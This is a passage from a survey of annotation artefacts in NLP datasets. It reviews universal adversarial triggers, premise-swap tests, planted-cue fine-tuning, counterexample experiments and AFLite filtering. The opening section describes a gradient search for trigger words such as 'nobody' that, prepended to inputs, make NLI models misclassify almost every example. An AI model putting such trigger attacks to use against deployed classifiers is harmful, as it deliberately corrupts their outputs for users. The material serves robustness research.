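Here $\nabla_e\mathcal{L}$ is the gradient of the loss, averaged over a batch of examples. The search repeats this step, testing the leading candidates on real examples because the formula is only an approximation.

On SNLI, the search found "nobody". Putting it in front of entailed hypotheses cut ESIM's accuracy on them from 89.5% to 0.03%. A second model labelled 99.4% of these hypotheses as contradictions. The words the search found also worked on a third model, which it had not used. "Nobody" cut that model's accuracy on entailed pairs from 90.9% to 0.5%.

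Wallace and colleagues then ranked SNLI's hypothesis words by their PMI with each label. All ten words they list as triggers for "contradiction" were in the top 3%, including "sleeping", "cats" and "nothing", and eight of the ten triggers for "neutral" were in the top 2%. The search did not use these rankings, so the match is good evidence that the models had learned the dataset's word cues. High-PMI words taken from the rankings were also effective triggers. For example, adding "tv" cut one model's accuracy on entailed pairs to 1.5%.

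Putting "nobody" in front of a sentence makes it ungrammatical and might reasonably suggest a negation, so that example exaggerates the fault. The trigger "tv" is more convincing because it doesn't negate anything. Triggers for "entailment" mostly failed, and only about half of them ranked near the top for that label. Wallace and colleagues suspect that models judge entailment largely by word overlap, which fits the results on HANS. Adding the same word to every hypothesis cannot increase that overlap.

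### Do models ignore the premise?

The triggers show that an inserted word can override the rest of the input, but not how much models rely on the hypothesis in ordinary sentences. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this by rewriting premises by hand. They picked SNLI test examples that either a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had labelled correctly, since these were the most likely to contain artefacts. One researcher edited each premise to change the correct label, leaving the hypothesis unchanged, and the other checked the result without seeing the intended label.

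In one example, the hypothesis is "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert". In the original premise, the girl is walking the ox through a green field, so the pair is a contradiction. The premise was edited so that she is on the ox's back in the Sahara, which makes the pair an entailment.

The researchers made 50 such edits for each of the six possible label changes. RoBERTa, trained on full SNLI pairs, labelled 90% of the edited examples correctly when the label changed from contradiction to entailment. It scored 76% to 78% on four of the other changes, but only 42% when the label changed from neutral to entailment. On 300 more examples from a related task, it scored about 75%. The word-counting model labelled only 16% of the edited SNLI examples correctly.

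Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that the full model uses the premise and does not overgeneralise from artefacts. The first claim is well supported, but the second is too strong. RoBERTa averaged about 73% over the six label changes, compared with 91% on SNLI's ordinary test set. Its 42% is also roughly what we would expect if the model treated added details and purposes as signs of neutrality, because it would then tend to predict neutral even when a new premise supported them. However, some of the edited pairs may have been harder.

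In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) replaced the hand edits with random swaps. They take an example that a model has labelled as entailment or contradiction and exchange its premise for one from another example. The hypothesis "The other men were shuffled around" might then be paired with the premise "The dog barked". The two sentences are almost certainly unrelated, so the label should become neutral. The model's "attentiveness" is the share of examples on which it changes its answer.

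Before using the method, the researchers checked 50 swapped pairs from each dataset by hand. All 50 MultiNLI pairs had the expected label, but only 70% of the SNLI pairs did, because many SNLI captions describe a man, a woman or a child who could be the same person in both sentences, so they left SNLI out. For paraphrase datasets, the swap should produce a pair with different meanings. The table gives results for up to twelve models per dataset, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa and T5.

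| Dataset | Task | Best score from one sentence | Majority baseline | Attentiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | NLI | 61.7% | 35.4% | 47–82% |
| RTE | NLI | 63.2% | 52.7% | 97–100% |
| WANLI | NLI | 55.7% | 48.3% | 98–100% |
| QQP | Paraphrase | 78.8% | 63.2% | 97–100% |
| PAWS | Paraphrase | 58.6% | 55.8% | 79–100% |

MultiNLI has the strongest partial-input baseline relative to the majority-class baseline, and also the least attentive models. But one sentence alone also predicts the label fairly well in QQP, and models trained on QQP nearly always responded to the swap. In PAWS, where one sentence hardly predicts the label, some models failed to respond to about a fifth of the swaps. A partial-input score is therefore a poor guide to how a full model will behave. GPT-3 became less attentive on MultiNLI as Elazar and colleagues put more solved examples in its prompt. With nine examples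 instead of none, its attentiveness fell from 93% to 62%, while its ordinary accuracy rose from 54% to 77%.

The swap test can miss reliance on artefacts, and it can also suggest it where there is none. A model that relies on word overlap will look attentive, because a random premise shares few words with the hypothesis. Inattention may also have a cause other than artefacts. Annotators wrote MultiNLI's neutral hypotheses to go with their premises, so models trained on it see hardly any unrelated pairs. When Elazar and colleagues added randomly paired examples to the training data, T5-large's attentiveness rose from 71.5% to 99.7% with no loss of ordinary accuracy. This result is at least as consistent with a gap in the training data as with a fixed tendency to ignore premises.

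The two papers' results differ less than their conclusions. RoBERTa-base labelled about 73% of Srikanth and Rudinger's edited SNLI examples correctly and changed its answer on 73% of Elazar and colleagues' swapped MultiNLI pairs. The measures are not equivalent, because the hand edits require one particular new label while the swap test counts any change. But in both tests the model usually used the premise, and its failures to do so were common enough to matter. The papers disagree mainly about whether to call this behaviour reliance on artefacts.

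### Removing a cue while keeping the label

A more direct test is to remove one cue from an example, keep the correct label and see whether the model becomes less confident. Ravuru and Srivastava built *UNMASK* to do this without a person choosing the cues.

First, GPT-4o reads 5,000 MultiNLI training examples in small batches, without their labels, and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any pair, for example by checking whether the hypothesis contains a word from a list of negations. Because the rules are executable, the program can count each pattern exactly and check later that an edit has removed it. Another model then checked the rules and the program merged duplicates, which left 172 of the 625 proposals.

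A statistical stage then keeps the patterns that go with a particular label. It measures this with the odds ratio:

$$\text{OR}=\frac{p(y\mid\text{cue})\,/\,\big(1-p(y\mid\text{cue})\big)}{p(y\mid\text{no cue})\,/\,\big(1-p(y\mid\text{no cue})\big)}$$

For example, about 53% of pairs with a negation word in the hypothesis are contradictions, which is odds of 1.13 to 1. The odds ratio is 2.86, so the odds for pairs without a negation word are about 0.39 to 1, or roughly 28% contradictions. A pattern had to pass a significance test on 70% of the examples, corrected for the number of tests, and another on the remaining 30%. Ravuru and Srivastava kept the ten patterns that scored best on a mix of strength, frequency and precision.

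The next check is on the trained model. On examples that contain the cue but have a different correct label, the model should predict the cue's usual label more often than it does when the cue is absent. All ten cues passed this check on both BERT and RoBERTa. This doesn't establish that the cue causes the predictions, because examples with the cue may differ from the rest in other ways.

For the causal test, GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the cue while keeping the relationship between the sentences. The rule confirms that the cue has gone, and a different language model, Qwen3-32B, judges whether the label still holds. If an edit fails, GPT-4o tries again with feedback. The effect on a model is the average change in the probability of the cue's label *y*:

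$$\overline{\Delta p}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big(p(y\mid x_j^{\text{edited}})-p(y\mid x_j)\Big)$$

A cue counts as confirmed if this probability falls by more than three percentage points and the fall is statistically significant. Nine of the ten cues met this standard on BERT and six on RoBERTa, in all three training runs of each model. The table shows six of the ten cues.

| Cue | Label | Odds ratio | Average fall in probability (points) | Confirmed on |
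|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | Entailment | 3.5 | 15.0 | Both |
| The hypothesis is over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.3 | 11.1 | Both |
| The hypothesis contains a negation word | Contradiction | 2.9 | 7.9 | Both |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise; "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.4 | 6.8 | BERT |
| Both sentences contain a word such as "all" or "never", and only one is negative | Contradiction | 8.1 | 10.1 | BERT |
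| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise; "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.0 | 7.4 | Neither |

The strength of a cue in the data is a poor guide to its effect on a model. Word overlap has one of the lower odds ratios but the largest effect. The result for the cue with the highest odds ratio is best read as inconclusive. The cue was confirmed on neither model, and Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that neither model uses it, but only 27 distinct examples of it survived the editing stage. By their own calculation, a test of that size had about a one in three chance of detecting the effect they observed. The average fall of 7.4 points was also larger than for two of the confirmed cues.

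The researchers also tested BERT on two sets of film reviews, SST-2 and IMDB. The method found words such as "terrible" and "superb" that strongly predict whether a review is favourable. Thirteen of these cues appeared in enough examples to test, and none was confirmed. On average, removing them changed the predicted probability by less than one point. The edits kept each review's sentiment, so BERT could apparently still recognise it from the remaining or replacement words. A model should behave this way when a word predicts the label because of its meaning. However, the experiment used only one training run, and a single word may matter little anyway in IMDB's long reviews.

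Some of the "artefacts" the method finds are doubtful. If a premise says that something always happens and the hypothesis says it never does, the two words are good evidence of a contradiction. When Ravuru and Srivastava applied the method to online comments labelled as toxic or not, it listed insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" as a spurious cue. Executable rules also cannot capture a cue that depends on topic or style.

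The edits can also change more than the cue. When an example contains several cues, GPT-4o removes them together by default, so the measured effect may overstate how much any one of them contributes. For instance, interjections passed the test on the online comments when the edits also removed other cues, but fell short on BERT when the edits removed only the interjections. A human reviewer checked 50 of the accepted NLI edits and found five that had narrowed or softened the original, including one that changed "never" to "rarely". Even a model that understood both sentences should become less sure of a contradiction after such an edit.

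## Controlled experiments with planted or amplified artefacts

A cue in an existing dataset appears alongside other features of the text, and edits that remove it may also change the meaning. When researchers plant a cue, they can control how often it agrees with the label and how easy it is to detect, while keeping the rest of the data the same. If a model's answers then follow the cue, the researchers know that planting it caused this behaviour.

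Jia and Wu (2026), in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, fine-tuned three open-weight language models with 8 to 9 billion parameters on 8,000 multiple-choice questions containing a planted cue. Every label was correct, and the tag "(Reward: 5)" stood next to the correct option and "(Reward: 0)" next to the others. When the researchers moved "(Reward: 5)" to a wrong option in the test questions, the models chose that option 97% to 100% of the time, compared with 12% to 16% for models trained without tags. With no tags in the test questions, the models still answered 72% to 78% correctly on average, so an ordinary test would not have revealed their dependence on the cue. Tags with the nonsense word "Florp" in place of "Reward" had just as strong an effect.

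Training on the tags may not have created all of this dependence. A version of Qwen3 fine-tuned only on general instructions followed a misplaced tag on 59.7% of questions, even though it had not been trained on the tags. Training on untagged questions may have suppressed a tendency the model already had.

### How reliable a cue has to be

Jia and Wu also varied how often the tag marked the correct option in maths questions. As the tag became more reliable in training, models followed misplaced tags more often. This rate rose steeply and was halfway through its rise when the tag was right about 86% to 94% of the time. A tag can have this effect even when few training examples carry it. When a perfectly reliable tag appeared in only 61 of 6,000 training questions, Qwen3's accuracy with misplaced tags was 50%, against 67% for a version trained without tags. For Gemma, another of the three models,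 the figures were 48% and 82%. These comparisons rest on one training run each.

In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar threshold in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for correct final answers. Their model could search the web or run Python code. They trained it on 500 factual questions and 500 maths questions, and added an irrelevant formatting instruction to the factual ones. When they later added this instruction to maths questions, the model searched the web 21.7 percentage points more often. The increase was still 11.7 points when 80% of the training questions with the instruction were factual, but it vanished at 70%.

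The model learned this shortcut only for a tool it had learned to use well. During training, its accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but barely changed on maths questions, and cues attached to the maths questions had little effect. The cue's meaning also mattered. Code-related cues attached to the factual questions increased searches by at most 3.5 points, whereas "Florp" succeeded. Yang and colleagues trained only one model per condition, so the exact threshold is uncertain.

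Planted cues don't always lower ordinary accuracy. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, trained 162 versions of Llama models on data with planted patterns, such as an irrelevant date in the correct answers. Raising the share of data with these patterns from 10% to 90% often reduced accuracy, but some scores on maths questions stayed level or rose. Jia and Wu's results suggest that such scores may not indicate robustness.

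### Easy cues and harder task features

Some reliance on a cue is what we'd expect even from a perfect learner. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, show this for a task with two labels, 0 and 1. Let $f^*(x)$ be the probability of label 1 given only the content that matters to the task, and let *s* be the value of the cue. If the cue and the content are independent once the label is known, a model that fits the training distribution exactly predicts

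$$\operatorname{logit} p(y=1\mid x,s)=\operatorname{logit} f^*(x)+\log\frac{p(s\mid y=1)}{p(s\mid y=0)}$$

where the logit is the logarithm of the odds. Suppose a cue appears in 90% of the examples with label 1 and 10% of those with label 0. Its presence multiplies the odds of label 1 by nine. If the content alone gives label 1 a probability of 30%, the cue raises it to 79% and reverses the prediction. But if the content settles the label, multiplying the odds by nine changes nothing. A perfect learner then has no use for the cue, and a model that still relies on it must do so for another reason.

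Jha, Lovering and Pavlick (2020), in *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?*, built toy tasks in which each input is a sequence of ten numbers. The label is 1 if the sequence has a "strong" feature, which stands for the real task. The "weak" feature, which stands for an artefact, is the presence of the number 2. The researchers started with 200,000 examples that each had both features or neither, then added up to 100,000 with only the strong feature and up to 100,000 with only the weak one.

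| Kind of example | Contains a 2 | Has the task feature | Label | Number in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Yes | Yes | 1 | 100,000 |
| Neither | No | No | 0 | 100,000 |
| Cue only | Yes | No | 0 | 0 to 100,000 |
| Task feature only | No | Yes | 1 | 0 to 100,000 |

The experiment used four task features of increasing difficulty: the sequence contains a 1, begins with a repeated number, has the same first and last number, or has two identical neighbours anywhere. To measure difficulty, the researchers trained the network to detect each feature and calculated its minimum description length (MDL), the number of bits needed to transmit the correct answers when a model trained on the answers already sent helps to encode the next batch. A feature that the network learns quickly needs few bits. Detecting a 1 took about 280 bits, and detecting identical neighbours took about 250,000.

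Across 1,191 trained networks, cue-only counterexamples improved accuracy on cue-only test examples but had no significant overall effect on examples with only the task feature, so networks could stop using the cue without learning to use the task feature. With the easiest task feature, they learned the right rule even when examples with both the cue and the task feature outnumbered cue-only examples by 10,000 to one. When the task feature was a pair of identical neighbours, equal numbers of these two types of example were usually not enough. The networks largely stopped using the cue but made only limited use of the task feature, except in some runs with very many feature-only examples.

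Adding a small number of counterexamples could lower accuracy on other kinds of example. The networks began with the rule that a 2 means label 1 and no 2 means label 0. As Jha and colleagues added up to about 2,000 feature-only examples, or 1% of the data, accuracy on such examples rose, but accuracy on "neither" examples stayed flat or fell. The networks seemed to switch to the rule that no 2 also means label 1, which uses the same cue in a new way. Accuracy rose on all four kinds of example only with larger numbers of counterexamples. When feature-only examples made up about 1% of the data, adding cue-only ones sometimes reduced accuracy too. Jha and colleagues suspect that the networks had come to rely on other weak features, such as pairs of numbers that happened to predict the label in training, but did not test this.

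Counterexamples of one kind also couldn't make up for a lack of the other. With only 0 or 10 feature-only examples in training, no number of cue-only examples improved accuracy on feature-only test examples for the hardest task. Much of this failure comes from ambiguity in the training data. If the task feature never appears without a 2, the rules "label 1 if the task feature is present" and "label 1 if both are present" fit every training example equally well. This matters in practice because cue-only examples are easier to make, and Jha and colleagues say most applied work on data augmentation had used only those. In NLI, for example, a template can produce many non-entailed pairs with high word overlap, but entailed pairs with little overlap usually need a human writer.

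Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, asked whether difficulty also predicts what pretrained language models learn. They compared the description lengths of the artefact *s* and the task feature *t*:

$$\text{relative extractability of } t=\frac{\mathrm{MDL}(s)}{\mathrm{MDL}(t)}$$

A higher ratio means the task feature is easier to detect relative to the artefact. The experiments used 20 generated datasets of English sentences, which a model had to judge as grammatical or not. In one dataset, the task feature is that the verb agrees with its subject, and the artefact is that the noun just before the verb is singular. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" has both. Changing "wound" to "wounds" leaves only the artefact.

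For each dataset, the researchers found the smallest share of examples with the artefact but not the task feature that a model needed in training to classify almost everything correctly. Models needed fewer of these examples when the task feature was easier to detect relative to the artefact. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the task feature was easier to detect than the artefact, T5 learned the right rule even if the two always occurred together in training. Since those training data fit both rules equally well, the preference must have come from the model.

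This could explain BERT's failure on HANS. Lovering and colleagues cite earlier work that recovered who did what to whom from BERT's internal representations with over 90% accuracy. BERT therefore has much of the information it needs, but word overlap may be easier to use. Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that the correlations don't prove that ease of detection causes a model to choose a feature. A more direct test would change how easy a cue is to detect without changing its link with the label. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) did something close to this with Llama 3 8B, which was trained on restaurant reviews in which mentions of ambiance went with high ratings. Tags naming the concepts in each review were added to the data. According to the paper, they made the correlation easier to learn.

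### Counterexamples in real training sets

Toy tasks leave out much of what makes real artefacts hard to remove. Jha and colleagues planted one cue at a time, whereas an SNLI hypothesis can have a negation, a verb and a length that all hint at the label. A counterexample to one cue may also support another, as with the MultiNLI pairs that contradict the overlap shortcut but have a negation in the premise. The number 2 is irrelevant to the toy task, so a model should learn to ignore it completely, but even a perfect NLI model has to use the word "nobody" to interpret sentences that contain it.

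Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, varied the number of counterexamples in real training data. They found 727 non-entailed pairs in MultiNLI whose hypotheses use only words from the premise, about 0.2% of the training set. After training on the full set, a randomly initialised BERT scored 49.9% on HANS, a pretrained BERT 62.5% and the largest RoBERTa 77.1%. The researchers then removed non-entailed pairs from the training set, starting with those that had the most word overlap. HANS accuracy fell steadily, and once they had removed 6.4% of the training data, most pretrained models did no better than chance. Removing the same number of random examples did not have this effect.

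Pretraining had therefore helped the models to generalise from a few counterexamples, rather than teaching them to handle these sentences regardless of the training data. The counterexamples made up far less than the 1% at which Jha and colleagues' small networks went wrong. The uneven improvement also fits this account. About 85% of the 727 pairs are of HANS's general overlap type, and RoBERTa-base scored 88.5% on that type but only 63.9% on subsequences and 70.0% on constituents.

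The counterexamples took longer to learn than the rest. BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI levelled off after about three passes through the training data, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until around the tenth. Stopping training when MultiNLI accuracy levelled off would therefore produce a more brittle model. BERT's accuracy on held-out counterexamples also rose during this time, so it was not just memorising the ones in the training set.

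Pretraining helped much less with QQP, a set of question pairs from Quora labelled as duplicates or not. Pairs with the same words are usually duplicates. The challenge set PAWS breaks this pattern with pairs such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?". BERT scored 36.1% on it and RoBERTa-base 42.6%. QQP has only 247 counterexamples of this kind, and they seem harder to learn from. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on about 12,000 examples, accuracy soon reached 100% on HANS but only about 90% on PAWS, whose sentences are longer and more complex. Harder features also needed more evidence in the toy tasks.

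Training BERT on QQP and related datasets at the same time raised its PAWS score to 45.9%. Removing 228 counterexamples from QQP lowered the score to 38.2%, while removing 228 random examples left it at 44.3%. Most of the benefit of the extra data thus depended on about 0.06% of QQP.

### Making the artefacts stronger

Reif and Schwartz (2023), in *Fighting Bias with Bias*, recommend testing robustness by training models on data with more artefacts. They object to the common practice of filtering artefacts out, because it misses subtle ones that models can still exploit. A model trained on filtered data may do well because it learned to overcome artefacts or because its training data contained fewer of them, and its score doesn't show which. Reif and Schwartz therefore remove counterexamples to the artefacts from the training set and test only on such counterexamples. They don't suggest collecting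 biased data on purpose.

They used three ways of identifying counterexamples without knowing the artefacts in advance:

- **Hard to learn:** RoBERTa-base gives the correct label a low average probability over the course of training.
- **Partial input:** a partial-input baseline, which for QQP sees only the first question, gives the correct label a low average probability.
- **Minority label:** a program groups examples that a trained model represents in similar ways, and the example's label is uncommon in its group.

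They applied these methods to MultiNLI, QQP, Adversarial NLI (ANLI) and WANLI, an NLI dataset designed to have fewer artefacts. The amplified training sets kept 79% to 87% of the original examples. The table compares RoBERTa-large's accuracy on the test counterexamples when trained on the full set with its accuracy when trained on the amplified set.

| Method | MultiNLI | QQP | WANLI | ANLI | Average fall (points) |
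|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to learn | 59.9% → 51.7% | 59.4% → 49.0% | 19.7% → 13.7% | 14.8% → 5.8% | 8.4 |
| Partial input | 79.7% → 68.2% | 78.6% → 60.3% | 59.5% → 43.5% | 34.9% → 16.0% | 16.2 |
| Minority label | 71.9% → 50.5% | 73.5% → 31.3% | 60.2% → 25.8% | 44.3% → 12.3% | 32.5 |

DeBERTa-large, a newer model, had average drops of 11.8, 15.4 and 31.1 points. Training on a random subset of the same size lowered RoBERTa's score by at most about two points, so the smaller amount of data does not explain the drops.

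The low scores are harder to interpret than the falls. The hard-to-learn examples were chosen because a related model did badly on them, and some may simply be difficult or mislabelled. The groups in the minority-label method may reflect real similarities in meaning as well as artefacts. But RoBERTa's 31.3% on QQP is well below the 50% expected from guessing between two labels, which suggests that it had learned to give each group's usual answer. The HANS results are better evidence because HANS was not used to choose the examples. After training on the amplified version of MultiNLI, RoBERTa's accuracy on non-entailed HANS pairs fell from 56.5% to 2.9%.

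When Reif and Schwartz then restored 20% of the minority-label counterexamples, the model recovered about half of its lost accuracy. Accuracy rose more slowly with further additions, and even restoring 70% did not return it to its original level. They see this as a reason to improve training methods as well as data. The existing methods they tried helped little when used with the amplified data alone. Giving less weight to examples that a bias model classified easily raised accuracy on the counterexamples from 50.5% to 50.7% on MultiNLI and from 31.3% to 33.1% on QQP. Keeping only the third of examples on which the model's confidence varied most gave 51.4% and 32.5%. Both methods rely on examples already in the training set, and Reif and Schwartz had removed most of the useful ones.

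## Removing examples: adversarial filtering

Adversarial filtering removes or replaces the examples in a dataset that a classifier predicts easily. These examples may contain an artefact, and the method can identify them without a list of suspected cues. But some examples are easy only because their label is obvious to anyone who understands the sentences. The method's success depends largely on whether it can distinguish these from examples that are easy because of an artefact.

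### From SWAG to WinoGrande

*SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) introduced adversarial filtering to build a test of everyday knowledge. Each question gives the start of a video caption, such as "On stage, a woman takes a seat at the piano", and four possible continuations. In most questions, the right answer is the video's real next caption and a language model wrote the other three. The researchers generated 1,023 wrong endings for each caption. They then repeatedly trained classifiers on part of the data to tell real endings from generated ones, and replaced the easily spotted generated endings in the rest with harder ones. The classifiers' accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance.

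These classifiers used only stylistic features, such as an ending's length, word choice and probability under a language model. Zellers and colleagues chose these features because they should not help predict what happens next in a video. People answered 88% of the questions in the finished dataset correctly, while the best models of the time scored below 60%.

BERT soon reached 86.7% on SWAG. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) found in *HellaSwag* that it still scored 74.8% without the caption, and 60.4% when the words of each ending were also shuffled. The filter had removed cues that its own classifiers could detect but left others that a stronger model could use. The language model that wrote the wrong endings was also part of the problem. When the researchers used BERT as the filter, its accuracy stayed around 75% on endings from SWAG's language model but fell below 30% on endings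 from the stronger GPT. They then built HellaSwag with GPT writing the wrong endings and BERT filtering them. BERT scored 47.3% on it, and people scored 95.6%.

When answers are generated, there is always a risk that a model will learn to recognise machine-written text. *WINOGRANDE* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) avoided this by having people write all the questions and using the filter only to delete some. The questions follow the Winograd Schema Challenge, an older test written by experts, and come in pairs of nearly identical sentences. In one pair from the older test, "it" refers to the trophy in "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too large", but to the suitcase when "large" is changed to "small".

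To keep workers from repeating themselves, the researchers gave each of them a random how-to article and asked them to build a pair of sentences around a word from it. The two sentences had to share at least 70% of their words. Workers wrote 77,000 questions, and 53,000 passed a check by three other workers. The researchers used 6,000 of these to fine-tune RoBERTa, then filtered the remaining 47,000 down to 12,282 with a new algorithm, AFLite (lightweight adversarial filtering).

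AFLite removed a question about a monkey that loved playing with balls but ignored blocks "because he found them exciting". The task is to work out what "them" refers to. A model can get the answer by matching the positive word "exciting" with the thing the monkey loved. Counting individual words would not reveal this pattern. But the pattern may not be an artefact, since a monkey that loves the balls probably does find them exciting.

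### How AFLite chooses what to remove

Le Bras and colleagues later gave AFLite a theoretical basis. The ideal result is the subset *S* of a dataset *D*, with at least *n* examples, whose labels are hardest to predict:

$$\min_{S}\;\mathcal{R}(\Phi,S,\mathcal{M})\quad\text{subject to}\quad S\subset D\ \text{and}\ |S|\ge n$$

Here Φ turns each example into a fixed list of numbers, its features, and $\mathcal{M}$ is a family of classifiers, usually linear. The representation bias, $\mathcal{R}$, is the average accuracy of these classifiers when trained on one part of *S* and tested on the rest.

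Finding the exact minimum is impractical because the number of possible subsets grows exponentially with the size of the dataset, as does the number of ways to split each subset. Le Bras and colleagues therefore break the representation bias down into a score for each example. If every split holds out the same number of examples, then

$$\mathcal{R}(\Phi,S,\mathcal{M})=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\tilde{p}(i)$$

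where the predictability score $\tilde{p}(i)$ is the probability that a classifier trained without example *i* predicts its label correctly. Removing the examples with the highest scores should lower the average. This is only an approximation to the ideal subset, because each removal also changes the training data and therefore the scores of the remaining examples. AFLite recalculates the scores after every round:

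1. Fine-tune a language model on a small random sample, set that sample aside, and use the model to compute features for all the other examples.
2. Split these examples at random into a training part of fixed size and a held-out part. Train a linear classifier on the first part and predict the labels of the second. Do this *m* times with different splits.
3. Give each example a score equal to its number of correct predictions divided by the number of times it was in the held-out part.
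4. Remove the *k* examples with the highest scores, or fewer if fewer than *k* reach a threshold *τ*.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when fewer than *k* examples reach the threshold or only *n* examples remain.

Suppose a sentence pair is held out five times and the classifiers predict its label correctly four times. Its score is 4/5, or 0.8. With a threshold of 0.75, the pair is a candidate for removal, but it stays in the dataset for that round if *k* other pairs score higher. With three correct predictions, its score would be 0.6, so it would stay.

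For the stricter of their two filtered versions of SNLI, Le Bras and colleagues used 64 splits per round, trained each classifier on 50,000 pairs and removed up to 10,000 pairs at a time. Each pair receives about 58 predictions in the first round. Cutting the dataset to 92,000 pairs takes about 40 rounds and 2,600 classifiers, which is practical because the classifiers are linear and the features never change. SWAG's method had to retrain its filtering models in every round.

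### A test with a planted artefact

Le Bras and colleagues first tried AFLite on artificial data with a known artefact. The two classes formed concentric circles, which a curved boundary could separate but a straight line could not. The researchers then added features that revealed the class of 75% of the points and were random noise for the rest. With these features, a linear classifier could do well without learning anything about the circles.

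The data had four versions, with different distances between the circles. A linear classifier scored 74–84% before filtering and 51–53% afterwards, about the same as guessing. The scores of a classifier that can draw curved boundaries fell much less, from 84–97% to 71–91%. The filter had removed most of the examples with the artefact and left a task that a suitable model could still learn.

This test favours AFLite because the linear classifiers could use the artefact but not the circles, so any example they predicted reliably was likely to contain the artefact. On SNLI, the features come from a RoBERTa model already trained on a sample of the task's data. A linear classifier can use those features to recognise a real contradiction as well as a telltale word, so a high predictability score may reflect either.

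### Accuracy on other test sets

Le Bras and colleagues tested whether filtering reduces brittleness by training RoBERTa-large separately on the full SNLI training set of 550,000 pairs, on 182,000 pairs selected by AFLite, and on 182,000 pairs selected at random. The table gives average accuracy over five random seeds, with standard deviations. The HANS figures cover only non-entailed pairs.

| Test | Full SNLI | Random 182,000 | Filtered 182,000 |
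|---|---|---|---|
| HANS, lexical overlap | 88.4% ± 2.2 | 56.6% ± 14.7 | 94.1% ± 3.5 |
| HANS, subsequence | 28.2% ± 3.4 | 19.6% ± 5.6 | 46.3% ± 6.0 |
| HANS, constituent | 21.7% ± 7.1 | 13.8% ± 2.9 | 38.5% ± 15.2 |
| World and commonsense knowledge | 51.8% ± 1.6 | 56.4% ± 0.8 | 53.9% ± 1.6 |
| Stress tests, competence | 77.9% ± 2.5 | 68.4% ± 3.0 | 79.1% ± 1.0 |
| Stress tests, noise | 79.8% ± 0.8 | 78.6% ± 0.4 | 79.5% ± 0.4 |

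Filtering improved all three HANS scores even though it removed two-thirds of the data. Removing the same amount at random lowered the scores, probably because it removed two-thirds of the counterexamples to the overlap shortcuts. Tu and colleagues had likewise shown in experiments on MultiNLI that accuracy on HANS depends on a small number of these counterexamples.

The size of the benefit over the full dataset is less certain. The gain of 18.1 points on subsequences is nearly six times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The gain of 16.8 points on constituents is only about 2.2 times its standard error, because the results after filtering varied widely between seeds.

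A change in the mix of labels could also account for some of the improvement. Le Bras and colleagues note that the filtered data contain many more neutral examples than contradictions. A model trained on them may answer "neutral" more often, which counts as correct on every non-entailed HANS pair. Its accuracy on the entailed pairs would show whether it had simply become less likely to answer "entailment", but the published figures don't include those pairs.

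The stress tests partly support the artefact explanation. As that explanation predicts, filtering made no real difference to accuracy on noisy inputs. But filtering also did not help on the distraction tests, where accuracy fell from 73.5% to 72.0%. Some of these tests add a negation to the hypothesis, so accuracy should have risen if filtering had stopped the model from treating negation as a sign of contradiction. The only clear benefit was therefore on the word-overlap cues in HANS.

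The researchers trained the models further on data from each of Adversarial NLI's three rounds before testing them. Training first on filtered SNLI instead of full SNLI raised accuracy from 58.5% to 65.1% in the first round, from 48.3% to 49.1% in the second and from 50.1% to 52.8% in the third. They did not repeat this experiment with different seeds or compare it with a random subset, so the two smaller gains are weak evidence.

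The loss of training data can also outweigh the benefit of filtering. Le Bras and colleagues used AFLite to reduce ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to 40% of its size, and tested image classifiers on ImageNet-A, a set of unusually difficult photographs. Their strongest classifier scored 20.6% when trained on all the data, 10.4% when trained on the filtered images and 8.5% when trained on a random 40%. They suggest that language tasks suffer less from lost training data because models such as RoBERTa have already learned a great deal in pretraining.

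### Filtering to make a benchmark harder

Le Bras and colleagues also used AFLite to estimate how much artefacts inflate benchmark scores. This time they filtered both the training and test data, and did so more strictly, which left 92,000 training pairs in SNLI. They did the same with MultiNLI and QNLI, in which a model decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. The partial-input models in the table received only the hypothesis or, for QNLI, only the answer sentence.

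| Dataset | RoBERTa, original | RoBERTa, filtered | Partial input, original | Partial input, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 92.6% | 62.6% | 72.0% | 48.5% |
| MultiNLI | 90.3% | 66.2% | 60.3% | 44.4% |
| QNLI | 93.7% | 77.7% | 63.9% | 59.4% |

The original paper's table swaps the MultiNLI and QNLI labels. The version here follows the paper's text, and is consistent with the 89.6% that RoBERTa-large scored on MultiNLI in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021).

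The smaller training set explains little of the drop on SNLI, since RoBERTa still scored 88.3% after training on 92,000 randomly chosen pairs. Repeated filtering lowered its score to 62.6%, compared with 72.1% when the researchers used one model to remove the most predictable pairs all at once, leaving a set of the same size.

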